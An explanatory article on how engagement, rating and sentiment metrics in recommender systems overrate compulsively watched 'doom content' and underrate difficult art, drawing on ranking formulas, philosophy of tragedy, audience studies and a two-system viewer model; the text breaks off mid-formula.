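# How engagement, rating and sentiment metrics misread dark content in recommender systems

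## What do recommender systems measure, and what is dark content?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, usually by predicting how the user will respond to each one. Such systems fill the Facebook feed, choose the videos YouTube offers next and arrange the films on a Netflix home page. Nobody can directly measure what a person gets out of a film or a news clip, so companies rank items by measurable substitutes, called proxies, such as watch time, star ratings and the emotional tone of a text.

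Sad, frightening and violent material can make these proxies overstate or understate how much a viewer values it. Suppose one viewer spends an hour on a video app watching floods and plane crashes, and afterwards wishes she had gone to bed. Another puts a film about the Holocaust on his watchlist and scrolls past it for weeks because no evening seems right for it, then finally watches it and counts it among the best things he has seen all year. In the log, her hour of viewing looks like strong interest, and his weeks of scrolling past look like a lack of it. Software that learned only from these logs would offer her more crashes and him fewer films of that kind.

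### How a feed gets its order

Facebook's ranking system is a convenient example because the company has described it publicly several times. *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System* (Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes four steps. Software first removes posts that violate the platform's policies, such as hate speech, bullying and calls for violence. A lightweight model then cuts the remaining pool to about 500 posts per user. Next, the system gives each of these posts a score representing its value to that user at that moment. Finally, it re-ranks the posts for diversity so that one topic or a few prolific posters do not dominate the screen.

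The cut to 500 saves computing power. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021), in *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, put the load at more than a thousand posts a day for each of more than two billion people, which is too many for the heavier neural networks that do the scoring. Their example is a user named Juan, whose friend has posted a video of her morning run and whose favourite page has posted an article about the Milky Way. Juan may be more likely to "like" the video and more likely to comment on the article. The predictions disagree, and the feed needs a single order, so Facebook combines them into one number. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

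$$\text{score}(u,p)=\sum_k w_k \, P(\text{response } k \mid u,p)$$

Here *P* is the estimated probability that user *u* will respond to post *p* in way *k* (a like, a comment, a share, a long look), and *w* is the weight the company gives that kind of response. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists over 100 prediction models for the feed. Some predictions count against a post, including that the user will hide it, report it or react to it angrily. Ranking in practice is more complicated than the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, mentions hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

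In 2023 Twitter, now X, published its formula, the first major social media platform to do so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported from a file in the released code that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. We can apply these weights to two posts with made-up probabilities. A photograph of a friend's garden has a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 0.5% chance of a reply. A clip of a collapsing bridge has a 3% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a retweet and a 2% chance of a reply.

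- Garden: 0.5 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.205
- Bridge: 0.5 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.575

The bridge scores nearly three times as high as the garden, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Replies account for almost all of its score, and a reply can be a condolence or an insult. If the reply weight were 2 instead of 27, the garden would score higher, 0.080 to 0.075. The order therefore depends on a judgement about what a reply is worth, which more accurate predictions can't supply. More recent documentation from X describes a much newer model making the predictions, but the final score is still a weighted combination of them.

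The probabilities themselves come out of past behaviour. Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, restate a model that YouTube's engineers published in 2016, in which the chance that a viewer watches video *i* next is

$$P(i \mid U,C)=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot u}}{\sum_{j} e^{v_j\cdot u}}$$

The vector *v* is a list of numbers that describes a video. The vector *u* describes the viewer and the situation (*U* and *C* in the formula), using watch history, searches, demographics, device and time of day. The better the two vectors match, the higher the probability, and the division makes the probabilities of all candidates add up to one. In the system as described here, watching an hour of crash clips moves *u* closer to the vectors for crash clips, whether the viewer was glad or sorry to have watched them.

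### Engagement, ratings and sentiment

Most proxies in use belong to one of three families. Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. It is plentiful because everyone who uses a service produces it, and ranking by it keeps people coming back. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2020 experiments in which Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed, and time spent fell by 20% and 10% respectively over three months. They caution that the ordinary feed in such comparisons contains much besides predicted engagement. Engagement data leave out the reason for the behaviour and how the person feels about it later. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues give the example of the "sad" reaction on Facebook, which one user clicks to console a friend and another clicks because she never wants to see such a post again.

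Companies often write as if engagement and enjoyment were the same. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes the aim as showing "content you enjoy and find interesting", then two sentences later says the models select content "you're most likely to engage with". *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, similarly values the company's recommender by the extra engagement it generates. Although the study suggests that higher retention should reflect greater consumer welfare, it models choice.

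Ratings are judgements that users give when asked, either as stars or as answers to a question such as whether a post was worth their time. The earliest recommenders relied on them. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how GroupLens asked readers of the Usenet discussion forum for single-keystroke ratings in the mid-1990s, and how Netflix also began with stars. Most people would not rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases instead. Ratings remain sparse, and platforms that survey a few users now train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform at Cunningham's workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which is weak. Participants also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. In addition, a single number combines enjoyment (having fun)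 with appreciation (finding something moving or meaningful).

A sentiment score is a number that software assigns to a text, an image or a reaction to rate how pleasant or unpleasant it is (its valence). Software can compute the score before anyone has watched the item, whereas watch time and star ratings require viewers. The score measures tone but not worth, and it can reflect the author's feelings rather than the readers'. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, who built a classifier of viewers' emotions for Facebook, note that a post by an excited author can make its readers angry.

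Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person does, from stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. Engagement is evidence of revealed preference, and ratings are evidence of stated preference. Sentiment is evidence of neither, since it describes the item or the mood around it. There are good reasons to rely on behaviour. Habib and Nithyanand point out that people often struggle to articulate what they like. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, list the advantages that researchers found in behavioural signals: they are more plentiful, avoid the ambiguity of rating scales, and show what people do rather than what they say. A viewer might give a Holocaust film five stars because giving it three seems indecent. Still, the woman with the crash clips sincerely wished she had gone to bed, and a ranking based only on her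 clicks doesn't account for that wish.

### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

YouTube made the best-known attempt to replace a bad proxy with a better one. Until 2012, its suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. YouTube later illustrated the problem with the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match. He clicks on a thumbnail that promises the footage but gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match, and the next video he tries is the same. The system counts both clicks as successes even though neither video has what he wanted.

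In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour time watched, and then announced the same change for search. Views dropped by 20% at once, while total viewing time rose. Cunningham and colleagues add that YouTube reported a long-term gain in retention. YouTube told video makers that people who watch more must be happier with what they have found, and mentioned in the same post that more viewing brings more revenue. Gamba and colleagues find both explanations in the literature, one about quality for viewers and one about advertising. The explanations differ on whose interests the new target mainly served, but Gamba and colleagues see no need to choose between them.

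Watch time gives little weight to a video that a viewer leaves after a few seconds, but it fully counts an hour that the viewer later regrets. YouTube acknowledged this problem in a 2021 account, whose writer admitted to having stayed up late watching random videos and said the company did not want viewers to regret their time. By then YouTube was also tracking "valued watch time", which counts only videos that viewers rate at four or five stars, and using a model to predict ratings for viewers who gave none. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the recommendation algorithm had shifted its focus to satisfaction in 2016. These claims all come from the company. Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value in retrospect.

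### Goodhart's law

The click episode is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Partnership on AI summarizes as the idea that using a metric as a goal changes what the metric means. Clicks were decent evidence of interest until YouTube began ranking videos by them. Ranking an enormous catalogue by clicks brought to the top videos whose thumbnails promised more than the videos delivered. Video makers then noticed that such videos did well and made more of them.

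Within months, creators were gaming watch time too. In a 2012 post, YouTube complained that some creators cut their videos short to raise the share that viewers finished, while others padded them to add minutes. The company told both groups that the trick would not work. Proxy failure is the general name for what happens when optimizing a proxy stops serving the goal it stood for, or harms it. Even a useful proxy can fail this way, because clicks can track value across most of a catalogue but not among the items with the most clicks, which are the ones ranked highest.

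### Dark content, doom content and difficult art

Dark content is media whose subject or tone is sad, frightening, violent or bleak, regardless of its merit. The definition covers both *King Lear* and a snuff-like compilation of accidents. People can usually tell from the item itself whether it is dark.

Doom content and difficult art are both defined by the viewer's considered judgement. Doom content is dark content that a viewer keeps consuming but on reflection judges not worth the time. Difficult art is work that is painful or demanding to take in but that the viewer judges worthwhile. No fixed list of titles can separate the two, because viewers can judge the same work differently. A long documentary about a famine may be the most important thing one person watches all year, but not worth the time for someone who has already seen six like it that week and lies awake afterwards. A viewer's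 judgement can also change within an evening. Someone with family near an earthquake has good reason to watch the first hour of coverage, but may think the fourth hour was a mistake.

Using considered judgement as the standard has drawbacks. People's verdicts change over time and with the wording of the question, and some partly reflect a wish to be the sort of person who likes serious films. But this standard lets us say that a viewing was a mistake. If watching something meant valuing it, the hour of crash clips would be valuable by definition and there would be nothing to investigate.

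Crossing what a viewer does with what the viewer thinks of it on reflection gives four cases.

| | Valued on reflection | Not valued on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Watched** | A war documentary that the viewer finishes and is glad to have seen. Watch time is high, rightly. | The hour of disaster clips. Watch time is high and overstates the value. |
| **Unwatched** | The Holocaust film during its weeks on the watchlist. Watch time is zero and understates the value. | A torture film that the viewer skips and would have hated. Watch time is zero, rightly. |

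The unwatched film that a viewer would value "on reflection" is by far the hardest case to count, because the viewer has not yet formed that judgement. Researchers can ask people about the clips they watched last night, but to learn what someone would think of a film he keeps avoiding, they have to get him to watch it or wait until he does. A low ranking makes this harder, because once a film stops appearing on the home page, the system collects no further evidence about it from that viewer, and the absence of viewing looks the same as indifference.

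The other proxies do not fully fill the gaps. Ratings can separate the documentary from the disaster clips if viewers provide them, but they come mostly from people who have watched the item, so they provide little information about the bottom row. A sentiment score may not separate any of the four, since all can be equally bleak.

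## Why do people value sad, grim and disturbing works?

People choose to watch plays that make them weep and read novels that frighten them, and many are glad afterwards that they did. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of tragedy. Hume gave its best-known statement in *Of Tragedy* (1757), where he described the "unaccountable pleasure" that spectators of a well-written tragedy take in sorrow, terror and anxiety, feelings that are disagreeable in themselves. He added that audiences are "pleased in proportion as they are afflicted".

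That proportion is the odd part. Children playing in the snow put up with cold fingers, but they would happily have the fun without the cold. Hume's spectators would not be happier with a play that upset them less. In 1681 Nahum Tate rewrote *King Lear* to spare Lear and Cordelia, and it would be strange to recommend his version because it is less distressing. Jonathan Gilmore, who gives both examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Tragedy* (2025), sets out the paradox as three claims that each sound plausible but cannot all be true:

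1. Properly appreciating some works of art involves an unpleasant feeling.
2. People do not take pleasure in having unpleasant feelings.
3. People take pleasure in properly appreciating those works.

The third claim matters most for recommender systems. If people value some tragedies without enjoying them, a survey of how much they enjoyed a film won't measure everything they got from it.

### Pleasure from pain

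Hume argues that relief from boredom only partly explains why people enjoy tragedy. The explanation came from the French critic Dubos, who thought that nothing is as disagreeable to the mind as having nothing to do, so any passion, even a miserable one, is better than boredom. In support, Hume observes that people in a gaming house crowd around the table with the highest stakes, even when the best players are at another table. But he objects that nobody would enjoy watching a real killing, even though it would relieve boredom more effectively than any play.

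Dubos's theory explains little about *King Lear*, but it explains the hour of crash clips fairly well. The clips pass the time and keep the viewer's mind off herself, and she can want that without thinking well of it later. Gilmore notes that people can desire something without judging it good, as in addiction.

Hume's own answer is that art turns the force of a painful feeling into delight. A terrible scene arouses sorrow, while the skill of the telling arouses delight. When the delight is stronger, it takes over the force of the sorrow and grows. His best evidence is a speech by Cicero about Verres, who had butchered a group of Sicilian captains. The speech delighted its audience even though they believed every detail, so their pleasure didn't depend on the story being fictional. The same eloquence on a dull subject would have seemed ridiculous.

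When the sorrow is stronger than the pleasure of good writing, good writing makes the sorrow worse. Hume gives several cases where a sad subject fails to please. No one would comfort a grieving parent with an eloquent account of the dead child. The historian Lord Clarendon hurried past the king's death because he and his readers were too deeply involved to bear it, although a later age would find it the most interesting part of the story. This shows that a viewer's closeness to the events matters as well as the quality of the work. Some scenes are too bloody, such as one in *The Ambitious Stepmother* in which an old man dashes his head against a pillar. And gloomy people tell their companions disastrous stories without any "spirit, genius, or eloquence", which leaves the listeners only uneasy. This seems much like the effect of a feed full of bad news.

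There are two objections to Hume's idea that grief is converted into pleasure, though they cast less doubt on his examples. First, nobody in the theatre feels raw grief at Cordelia's death and then notices it turning into pleasure. As Gilmore argues, the audience has one response, to the death as the actors stage it. Second, if grief lost all its unpleasantness, it is doubtful that it would still be grief, and a different feeling may have replaced it.

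*The Pleasures of Tragedy* (Feagin, 1983) argues that the pleasure comes from how we respond to our own distress. Cordelia's death in *King Lear* hurts spectators, who then take satisfaction in being people whom cruelty and injustice hurt. The satisfaction therefore depends on the pain. This account also makes spectators sound rather self-absorbed. Rousseau complained in 1758 that theatre audiences applaud their own humanity for pitying ills they could have cured. People of no great virtue also cry at plays, so crying is poor evidence of good character.

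Another difficulty is that paying attention to one's own reactions tends to break the absorption that produced them. One reply is that this second response comes after the play is over. If so, some of a tragedy's value arises after the viewer has stopped watching, when the media player has no more behaviour to record.

### Value without pleasure

Other philosophers reject the claim that audiences take pleasure in tragedy, or at least deny that pleasure is why they seek it out. Gilmore quotes Aaron Ridley's remark that successful tragic drama "is simply not all that pleasing". Aaron Smuts points out that people often describe such works as gut-wrenching and devastating, which are not words they use for pleasant experiences. In his view, they want an experience that engages their thoughts, senses and feelings together, and that would do them too much harm in real life. Flint Schier thinks they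 want to understand suffering. A person caught up in a real disaster may be too worried about her own safety to take in what is happening to anyone else, and a play removes that worry.

In *Acknowledgement and the paradox of tragedy*, Evers and Deng (2015) take a position between the two camps. They propose that tragic art appeals to people partly because it acknowledges the sad aspects of life, and they tentatively explain why this acknowledgement gives pleasure.

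The main problem with the view that people value tragedy for what it teaches is that they watch the same tragedies repeatedly. If the lesson made the pain worthwhile, a second viewing should be worth much less, though perhaps people learn more each time, or learn the same thing in a different way. A more awkward objection is that people may only want the feeling of having learned something. Aristotle required the events of a tragedy to be credible, which is a weaker demand than truth. If the feeling is enough, the theory becomes another theory about pleasure. Defenders can answer that people enjoy seeming to learn only because they generally enjoy learning, just as artificial sweeteners taste good only to creatures that like sugar. The objection still has some force for survey design, because a viewer who calls a film thought-provoking is reporting an impression and may not have learned anything.

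We don't have to choose a single explanation, since different works may reward people in different ways. Most of this argument relies on examples and introspection, but psychologists have studied whether ordinary viewers separate the pleasure of a film from its other rewards.

### Measuring appreciation separately from enjoyment

Oliver and Bartsch (2010), in *Appreciation as Audience Response*, started by asking 141 people to complete sentences such as "I really like a movie when the movie makes me ___". They turned the answers into 80 statements, and 268 American undergraduates rated the last full-length film they had seen on each one, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together statements that people tend to answer alike. Four kinds of favourable response emerged:

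- Fun: "It was fun for me to watch this movie."
- Moving or thought-provoking experience: "I found this movie to be very meaningful" and "I was moved by this movie."
- Suspense: "I was at the edge of my seat while watching this movie."
- Lasting impression: "This movie will stick with me for a long time."

Statements containing words like "artistic" mostly grouped with the moving and thought-provoking ones instead of forming their own group. Complaints that a film was dull, shallow or cheap-looking formed a single group. The students could apparently say in what way a film was good more easily than in what way it was bad.

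The same students also rated the statements "I enjoyed this movie" and "I appreciated this movie". The two ratings had a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the two words overlap heavily in casual use. In a second study, the researchers first told 285 students that people sometimes enjoy a film without appreciating it, or the reverse. These students' ratings had a correlation of only 0.23.

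The researchers randomly assigned these students to rate either a film from one of three lists or the last film they had seen. The average ratings out of 7 were as follows.

| Films | Enjoyment | Appreciation | Moving or thought-provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (*Schindler's List*, *Hotel Rwanda*) | 5.80 | 6.53 | 6.19 |
| Light (*American Pie*, *Wedding Crashers*) | 6.45 | 4.64 | 3.22 |
| Action, thriller and horror (*Casino Royale*, *Saw*) | 5.87 | 4.70 | 3.35 |
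| Last film seen | 6.20 | 5.03 | 4.05 |

The group of films that included *American Pie* scored 0.65 points higher on enjoyment than the group that included *Schindler's List*, but the serious films scored 1.89 points higher on appreciation. The pattern also held after the researchers statistically removed the differences between lists. In that analysis, moving and thought-provoking experience strongly predicted appreciation (a standardized weight of 0.58) but barely predicted enjoyment (0.03), while fun strongly predicted enjoyment (0.65) and only weakly predicted appreciation (0.12).

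The fall in the correlation from 0.51 to 0.23 probably overstates the instruction's effect. The researchers had chosen the serious and light films because students in a pretest appreciated the former and merely enjoyed the latter, and that selection lowers the correlation whatever the wording. In a third study, students watched *The Graduate*, *Blade Runner* and *Dr. Strangelove* in a cinema as part of a class and rated the plain statements again, without the instruction. The correlation was above 0.65 for every film. People seem able to tell enjoyment from appreciation when asked, but they mostly don't do so otherwise, and star rating systems don't ask users to make the distinction.

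The high enjoyment score for serious films (5.80) also needs some care, because students rated the film they liked best from their list. The score therefore excludes serious films they had avoided, such as a Holocaust film, or had watched and hated. The participants were also American students reporting on themselves, which Oliver and Bartsch say may have inflated the importance of fun.

In the first two studies, being moved or made to think was the strongest predictor of a lasting impression. In the cinema study, fun was a slightly stronger predictor for two of the three films. The ratings of lasting impression all record how memorable people felt a film was when they answered, and the researchers did not check again months later.

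In *Entertainment as Pleasurable and Meaningful*, Oliver and Raney (2011) studied why people choose entertainment, whereas appreciation is a response to it. They distinguish pleasure-seeking (hedonic) motives from truth-seeking (eudaimonic) ones. People with eudaimonic motives use entertainment to grapple with questions such as what life is for. Oliver and Raney treat the two motives as separate dimensions, so a person can score high on both. A recommender system would therefore be wrong to sort its users into those who like serious films and those who like fun, because the same person may want *Hotel Rwanda* one evening and *Wedding Crashers* the next.

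### The distancing-embracing model

In 2017 Winfried Menninghaus and his colleagues drew on psychological research to propose a two-factor model of how negative feelings can contribute to the enjoyment of art. Distancing, which comes from things like knowing that a film is fiction, keeps painful feelings far enough away that they do not spoil the experience. Embracing covers what the audience can then enjoy, including the interplay of positive and negative emotions, the artistry of the piece and the company of other viewers. Gilmore describes embracing as dependent on distancing, because a viewer overwhelmed by grief or fear has no attention to spare for the camerawork.

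This would explain why Clarendon's readers, who had no distance from the king's death, responded differently from later readers, who could find the same pages absorbing. But Gilmore raises several objections to such explanations. If distance works by weakening the feeling, it doesn't easily explain why some audiences report intense distress and value the work for it. Distance also seems to conflict with absorption, since a story usually has to draw people in before it can upset them, and people absorbed in it aren't dwelling on the fact that it is a story. Finally, the more distance reduces the pain, the less need there is for any pleasure to make up for it.

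Fiction cannot be the only source of distance either, since Cicero's audience knew that Verres had really killed those men. *The Pleasures of Documentary Tragedy* (Friend, 2007) argues that documentaries with particular qualities could also produce the pleasure of tragedy. Distance might instead come from watching a representation of something, with no danger to oneself and no way to intervene. But the woman watching crash clips in bed is also safely watching a representation, so distance may be needed for valuing a dark work, but it does not distinguish *Schindler's List* from an hour of accidents.

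### Sad music

Music offers a partial check on these ideas, since a sad piece without words has no characters to pity and no plot to learn from. Taruffi and Koelsch (2014), in *The Paradox of Music-Evoked Sadness*, surveyed 772 people aged 16 to 78 online. About half had grown up in Europe and 29% in Asia. The survey offered the respondents a list of possible rewards, mostly drawn from the philosopher Jerrold Levinson, and they rated how far they agreed with each. The answers fell into four groups:

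- No "real-life" implications: listeners can feel sadness without anything having gone wrong.
- Imagination: for instance, a listener imagines having the same expressive power as the music.
- Emotion regulation: listeners feel better afterwards.
- Empathy: listeners share the sadness as though the music were another person.

Respondents gave the absence of real-life implications the highest ratings, which roughly fits a theory of distance. But when asked when they listen to sad music, they most often described their own emotional distress, including break-ups, bereavements, arguments and stress at work or university. This category received 470 mentions, against 184 for the next, loneliness and other social situations. Among those who often felt sad while listening, memory was the most important way the music made them sad. Many people evidently turn to sad music because of something in their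 lives, even if they also like that the music itself has no consequences.

When Taruffi and Koelsch asked which emotions sad music often evoked, respondents could choose several, and more chose nostalgia (76%), peacefulness (57.5%) and tenderness (51.6%) than sadness (44.9%). Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether the sadness that listeners report is the everyday kind. According to *The pleasures of sad music*, a systematic review, some think that music only reminds people of emotions, while others think it arouses real ones.

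The survey's researchers also looked up 124 of the instrumental pieces that respondents had named as favourites. They used a commercial database that estimates valence from acoustic features such as pitch, timbre and mode. The average was 0.13 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). That score reasonably describes the sound, but listeners can feel a different emotion from the one they perceive in a piece. *Influence of trait empathy on the emotion evoked by sad music* uses this distinction to explain why people seek out sad music.

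Nearly two thirds of the respondents called themselves music lovers, and only ten said they were not. A voluntary survey about sad music is also unlikely to attract people who can't stand it. Even so, a few respondents said they listen to it only in a good mood, because it prolongs a bad one. *Memorable Experiences with Sad Music* cites research in which sadness induced by music biased people's thinking in much the same way as sadness about events in their own lives. Another sad song could therefore be a bad recommendation for someone prone to brooding, even if she would play it to the end. Taruffi and Koelsch found that 54.4% of respondents leaned towards liking sad music when sad, compared with 32.7% when in a positive mood. A music service could easily detect that pattern, but play counts would not show whether the song had consoled the listener or kept her awake.

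### Horror and curiosity

Horror is harder to explain through sympathy or insight. Aikin's eighteenth-century essay *On the Pleasure Derived from Objects of Terror* called the delight in pure terror a "paradox of the heart" that was much harder to solve, because fear on its own does not engage our moral feelings. She noted how greedily people take in stories of ghosts, murders, earthquakes, fires and shipwrecks. Her list includes both ghost stories and disaster news, and the same thing may well attract people to both.

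Morbid curiosity is an obvious possible explanation. The philosopher Noël Carroll argues that the pleasure of a horror film comes from learning about the unknown, usually a monster, and that disgust accompanies the discovery. The psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues (2013) proposed a different source of pleasure, "benign masochism", in which the body reacts to something harmless, such as a roller coaster, as if it were a threat, and the person realizes there is no danger and enjoys the mastery of mind over body. Gilmore accepts that this may describe what happens, but suggests that pleasure may be replacing fear rather than fear turning into pleasure.

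Rozin's idea seems to suit a haunted-house film better than a film about genocide. Viewers can laugh afterward at having been afraid of a man in a mask, but they can't laugh in the same way at their sadness about people who really died. Curiosity would explain a click on a video of a collapsing bridge as well as it explains buying a ticket to *Saw*, but it doesn't explain whether people are glad they watched.

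There is less direct evidence from viewers here. Oliver and Bartsch cite earlier research that links a preference for horror to sensation seeking, a taste for new and intense experiences. In their second study, suspense was associated with stronger arousal and less pleasant emotions. It did not correlate with enjoyment (0.01) but correlated moderately with appreciation (0.35), which surprised them. However, they grouped horror films with titles like *Transformers*, so the result is only weak evidence about horror by itself.

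### What a metric would have to detect

This research links choice, among other features, to valued dark experiences. Some philosophers hold that people can bear painful art because they know they can stop. Gilmore cites Berys Gaut's objection that a viewer can feel entirely free to look away from a disgusting scene and still find it just as disgusting. People can also value a work they did not pick. The students who watched *The Graduate* as classwork still gave it an average of 5.20 out of 7 for lasting impression. A platform can usefully record whether somebody searched for a film or autoplay started it, but that record does not show whether the viewer felt able to stop.

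Fictional or artistic framing is partly easier to detect, because catalogues already label dramas, documentaries and horror films. But these labels don't distinguish a documentary about a massacre that has the artistic shaping Hume admired in Cicero from one that is closer to his gloomy companions reciting disasters. The two documentaries could have the same subject matter and emotional tone.

Reflection is the feature most closely tied to the definition of difficult art, but a media player cannot detect it. Measuring it requires asking viewers, preferably after some time has passed, or using a model to predict their answers, which a later section covers. The wording of a survey would matter a great deal, because "This movie will stick with me" could come from someone who is grateful for a film or from someone who wishes she could forget it. The survey would also have to ask whether she was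 glad to have seen it.

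## How can one measure overrate doom content and underrate difficult art?

A platform that ranks by recorded behaviour can keep recommending crash clips to a viewer who goes on watching them after she has stopped wanting to, and can fail to show a bleak film to someone who would love it. Theorists have modelled both errors, though the two main models are mathematical and not specifically about dark content. They show what would have to be true of viewers and catalogues for watch time to mislead a platform, but not how often it does.

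### An impulsive and a reflective viewer

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. Had the bowl held salad, refilling it would have been fine. The paper models the platform as a well-meaning host that aims only to make its users happy, so any harm it does comes from misreading their behaviour, not from a wish to sell advertising.

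The model divides the viewer into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the viewer's real ones. The viewer watches a stream of items, which we can think of as clips of equal length. When an item appeals to system 1, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Only when it doesn't does system 2 get to decide whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

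- *v̄* is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of what the viewer could otherwise do in the time one item takes, such as sleep.
- *q*, the "span", is the probability after each item that system 2 still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item hooks system 1.

A session then has two phases. During the first, system 2 still wants to watch. If it wants another item with probability *q* each time, this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net value of *v̄* − *W*. The second phase begins when system 2 has had enough, but the viewer cannot leave until an item fails to hook system 1. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These bring system 2 nothing and cost it *W* each. Adding the phases together gives the expected number of items watched, *T*, and the expected net value,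 *S*:

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

These formulas hold as long as *S* is not negative. If *S* would be negative, the viewer anticipates this using system 2 and does not open the app, so both numbers are zero.

Suppose that *W* is 1, *v̄* is 2 and *q* is 0.8, so the viewer wants five items on average. These are made-up values, and only the moreishness changes from row to row.

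| Moreishness *p* | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 (14 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

Each unwanted item makes the session one item longer and lowers its value by *W*. As *p* rises, *T* grows at the rate 1/(1 − *p*)² and *S* falls at the rate *W*/(1 − *p*)². A platform that can adjust only moreishness and aims for the longest session will therefore raise *p* until the viewer is barely willing to come, at which point her net value is zero. This is the paper's central result about moreishness, and the proof uses only these two rates.

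If the platform goes slightly further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and note that it would puzzle someone reading the logs, since engagement would have risen with every change until it fell to zero.

If the platform had instead found more absorbing material, with *q* at 0.9 and *p* at 0, the viewer would again watch ten items, but she would want all of them, and her net value would be 10 instead of 0. A platform that measured only session length could not distinguish the two cases.

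### When longer sessions are better

Gripping material isn't necessarily bad. In another of the paper's examples, moreishness and value rise together, as they might in a documentary whose suspense keeps people watching and also helps them follow the story. With the same numbers as before, but with *v̄* equal to 2 + *p*, the viewer does best when *p* is about 0.55, where she watches 6.2 items for a net value of 6.5. Up to that point, longer sessions are better for her. A platform that maximizes session length raises *p* to about 0.9, where she watches 14.5 items for a net value of zero.

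*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) describes a similar curve for a recommender whose target includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly, an example of Goodhart's law.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove a more general result about the content that maximizes session length and the content that maximizes value. If each does strictly better than the other on its own measure, then at least one of two things must be true of the content with the longest sessions: it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. This is because longer sessions that don't come from greater moreishness have to come from a longer span. But with a longer span and no more moreishness, the viewer could be worse off only if each item were worth less to her.

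Their example of the second possibility is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. A true-crime case stretched over ten episodes would also fit. The viewer watches for ten hours because she wants to know who did it and can't find out sooner, not because she is hooked against her better judgement.

The same result explains how session length can underrate difficult art. A ten-minute film about a massacre might be worth 6 to a viewer and leave her wanting nothing more that evening, so that *q* and *p* are both 0. She watches one item and gets a net value of 5, but the platform records a session a tenth as long as the one with ten crash clips, which was worth nothing to her. A work that makes people want to stop and think does badly on session length because they stop watching.

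Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement leaves the viewer nearly as well off as she could be if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. A catalogue that contains both *Hotel Rwanda* and accident compilations is unlikely to meet the second condition, and it also fails the first if people watch the compilations compulsively.

### What the model leaves open

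Platforms can measure more than session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with the length of the preceding session. If items hook system 1 more reliably than they hold system 2's interest (*p* greater than *q*), users should report less value as sessions grow beyond some length. They also suggest counting visitors. A change that lengthens sessions but reduces the number of visitors looks like junk food, while one that increases both looks more like salad.

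Moreishness depends on the interface as well as the clip. Autoplay raises *p* by making system 2 less likely to regain control, while a suggested break lowers *p*. If many people leave at the break, that is a sign they had already stopped wanting to watch.

Some of the model's assumptions matter a good deal for dark content. It assumes that the viewer predicts correctly, on average, what a visit will be worth to her. A real viewer may open the app every night for five minutes of news and be surprised each time by how long she stayed. She would be in the last row of the table, losing 4 on every visit, but the visitor count would not show it because she keeps coming back. The model also treats items as independent draws from an unchanging mix, so it leaves out habits that build up over weeks. However, the result does not depend on system 2 losing interest all at once. The viewer's behaviour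 is qualitatively similar in the paper's version where interest fades gradually.

In both the model and the definition of doom content, the viewer's reflective judgement counts as correct. But some of what people dismiss the next morning as a waste of time may have been rest they needed.

Above all, the model does not predict which content has a high *p*. Field evidence is needed to show whether disaster clips are more moreish than cookery videos.

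### Popular and niche items

Kleinberg and colleagues can explain the error with a single viewer. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) explains another error, which arises because viewers differ, even though none of them has trouble with self-control.

In the model, a viewer visits a platform repeatedly. At each visit the platform shows a set of items, and the viewer either picks the best of them or leaves to do something else. Most viewers prefer popular items and a minority prefer niche ones. The platform does not know at first which viewers prefer which, but it can learn from what they pick. Engagement measures whether the viewer picked something from the set, but not how much she valued it.

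The choices follow a logit rule, which is a standard way of modelling choices that are partly unpredictable. Give each item *i* an attraction *a*, which is larger the more the viewer likes it, and give the option of leaving an attraction of 1. Then

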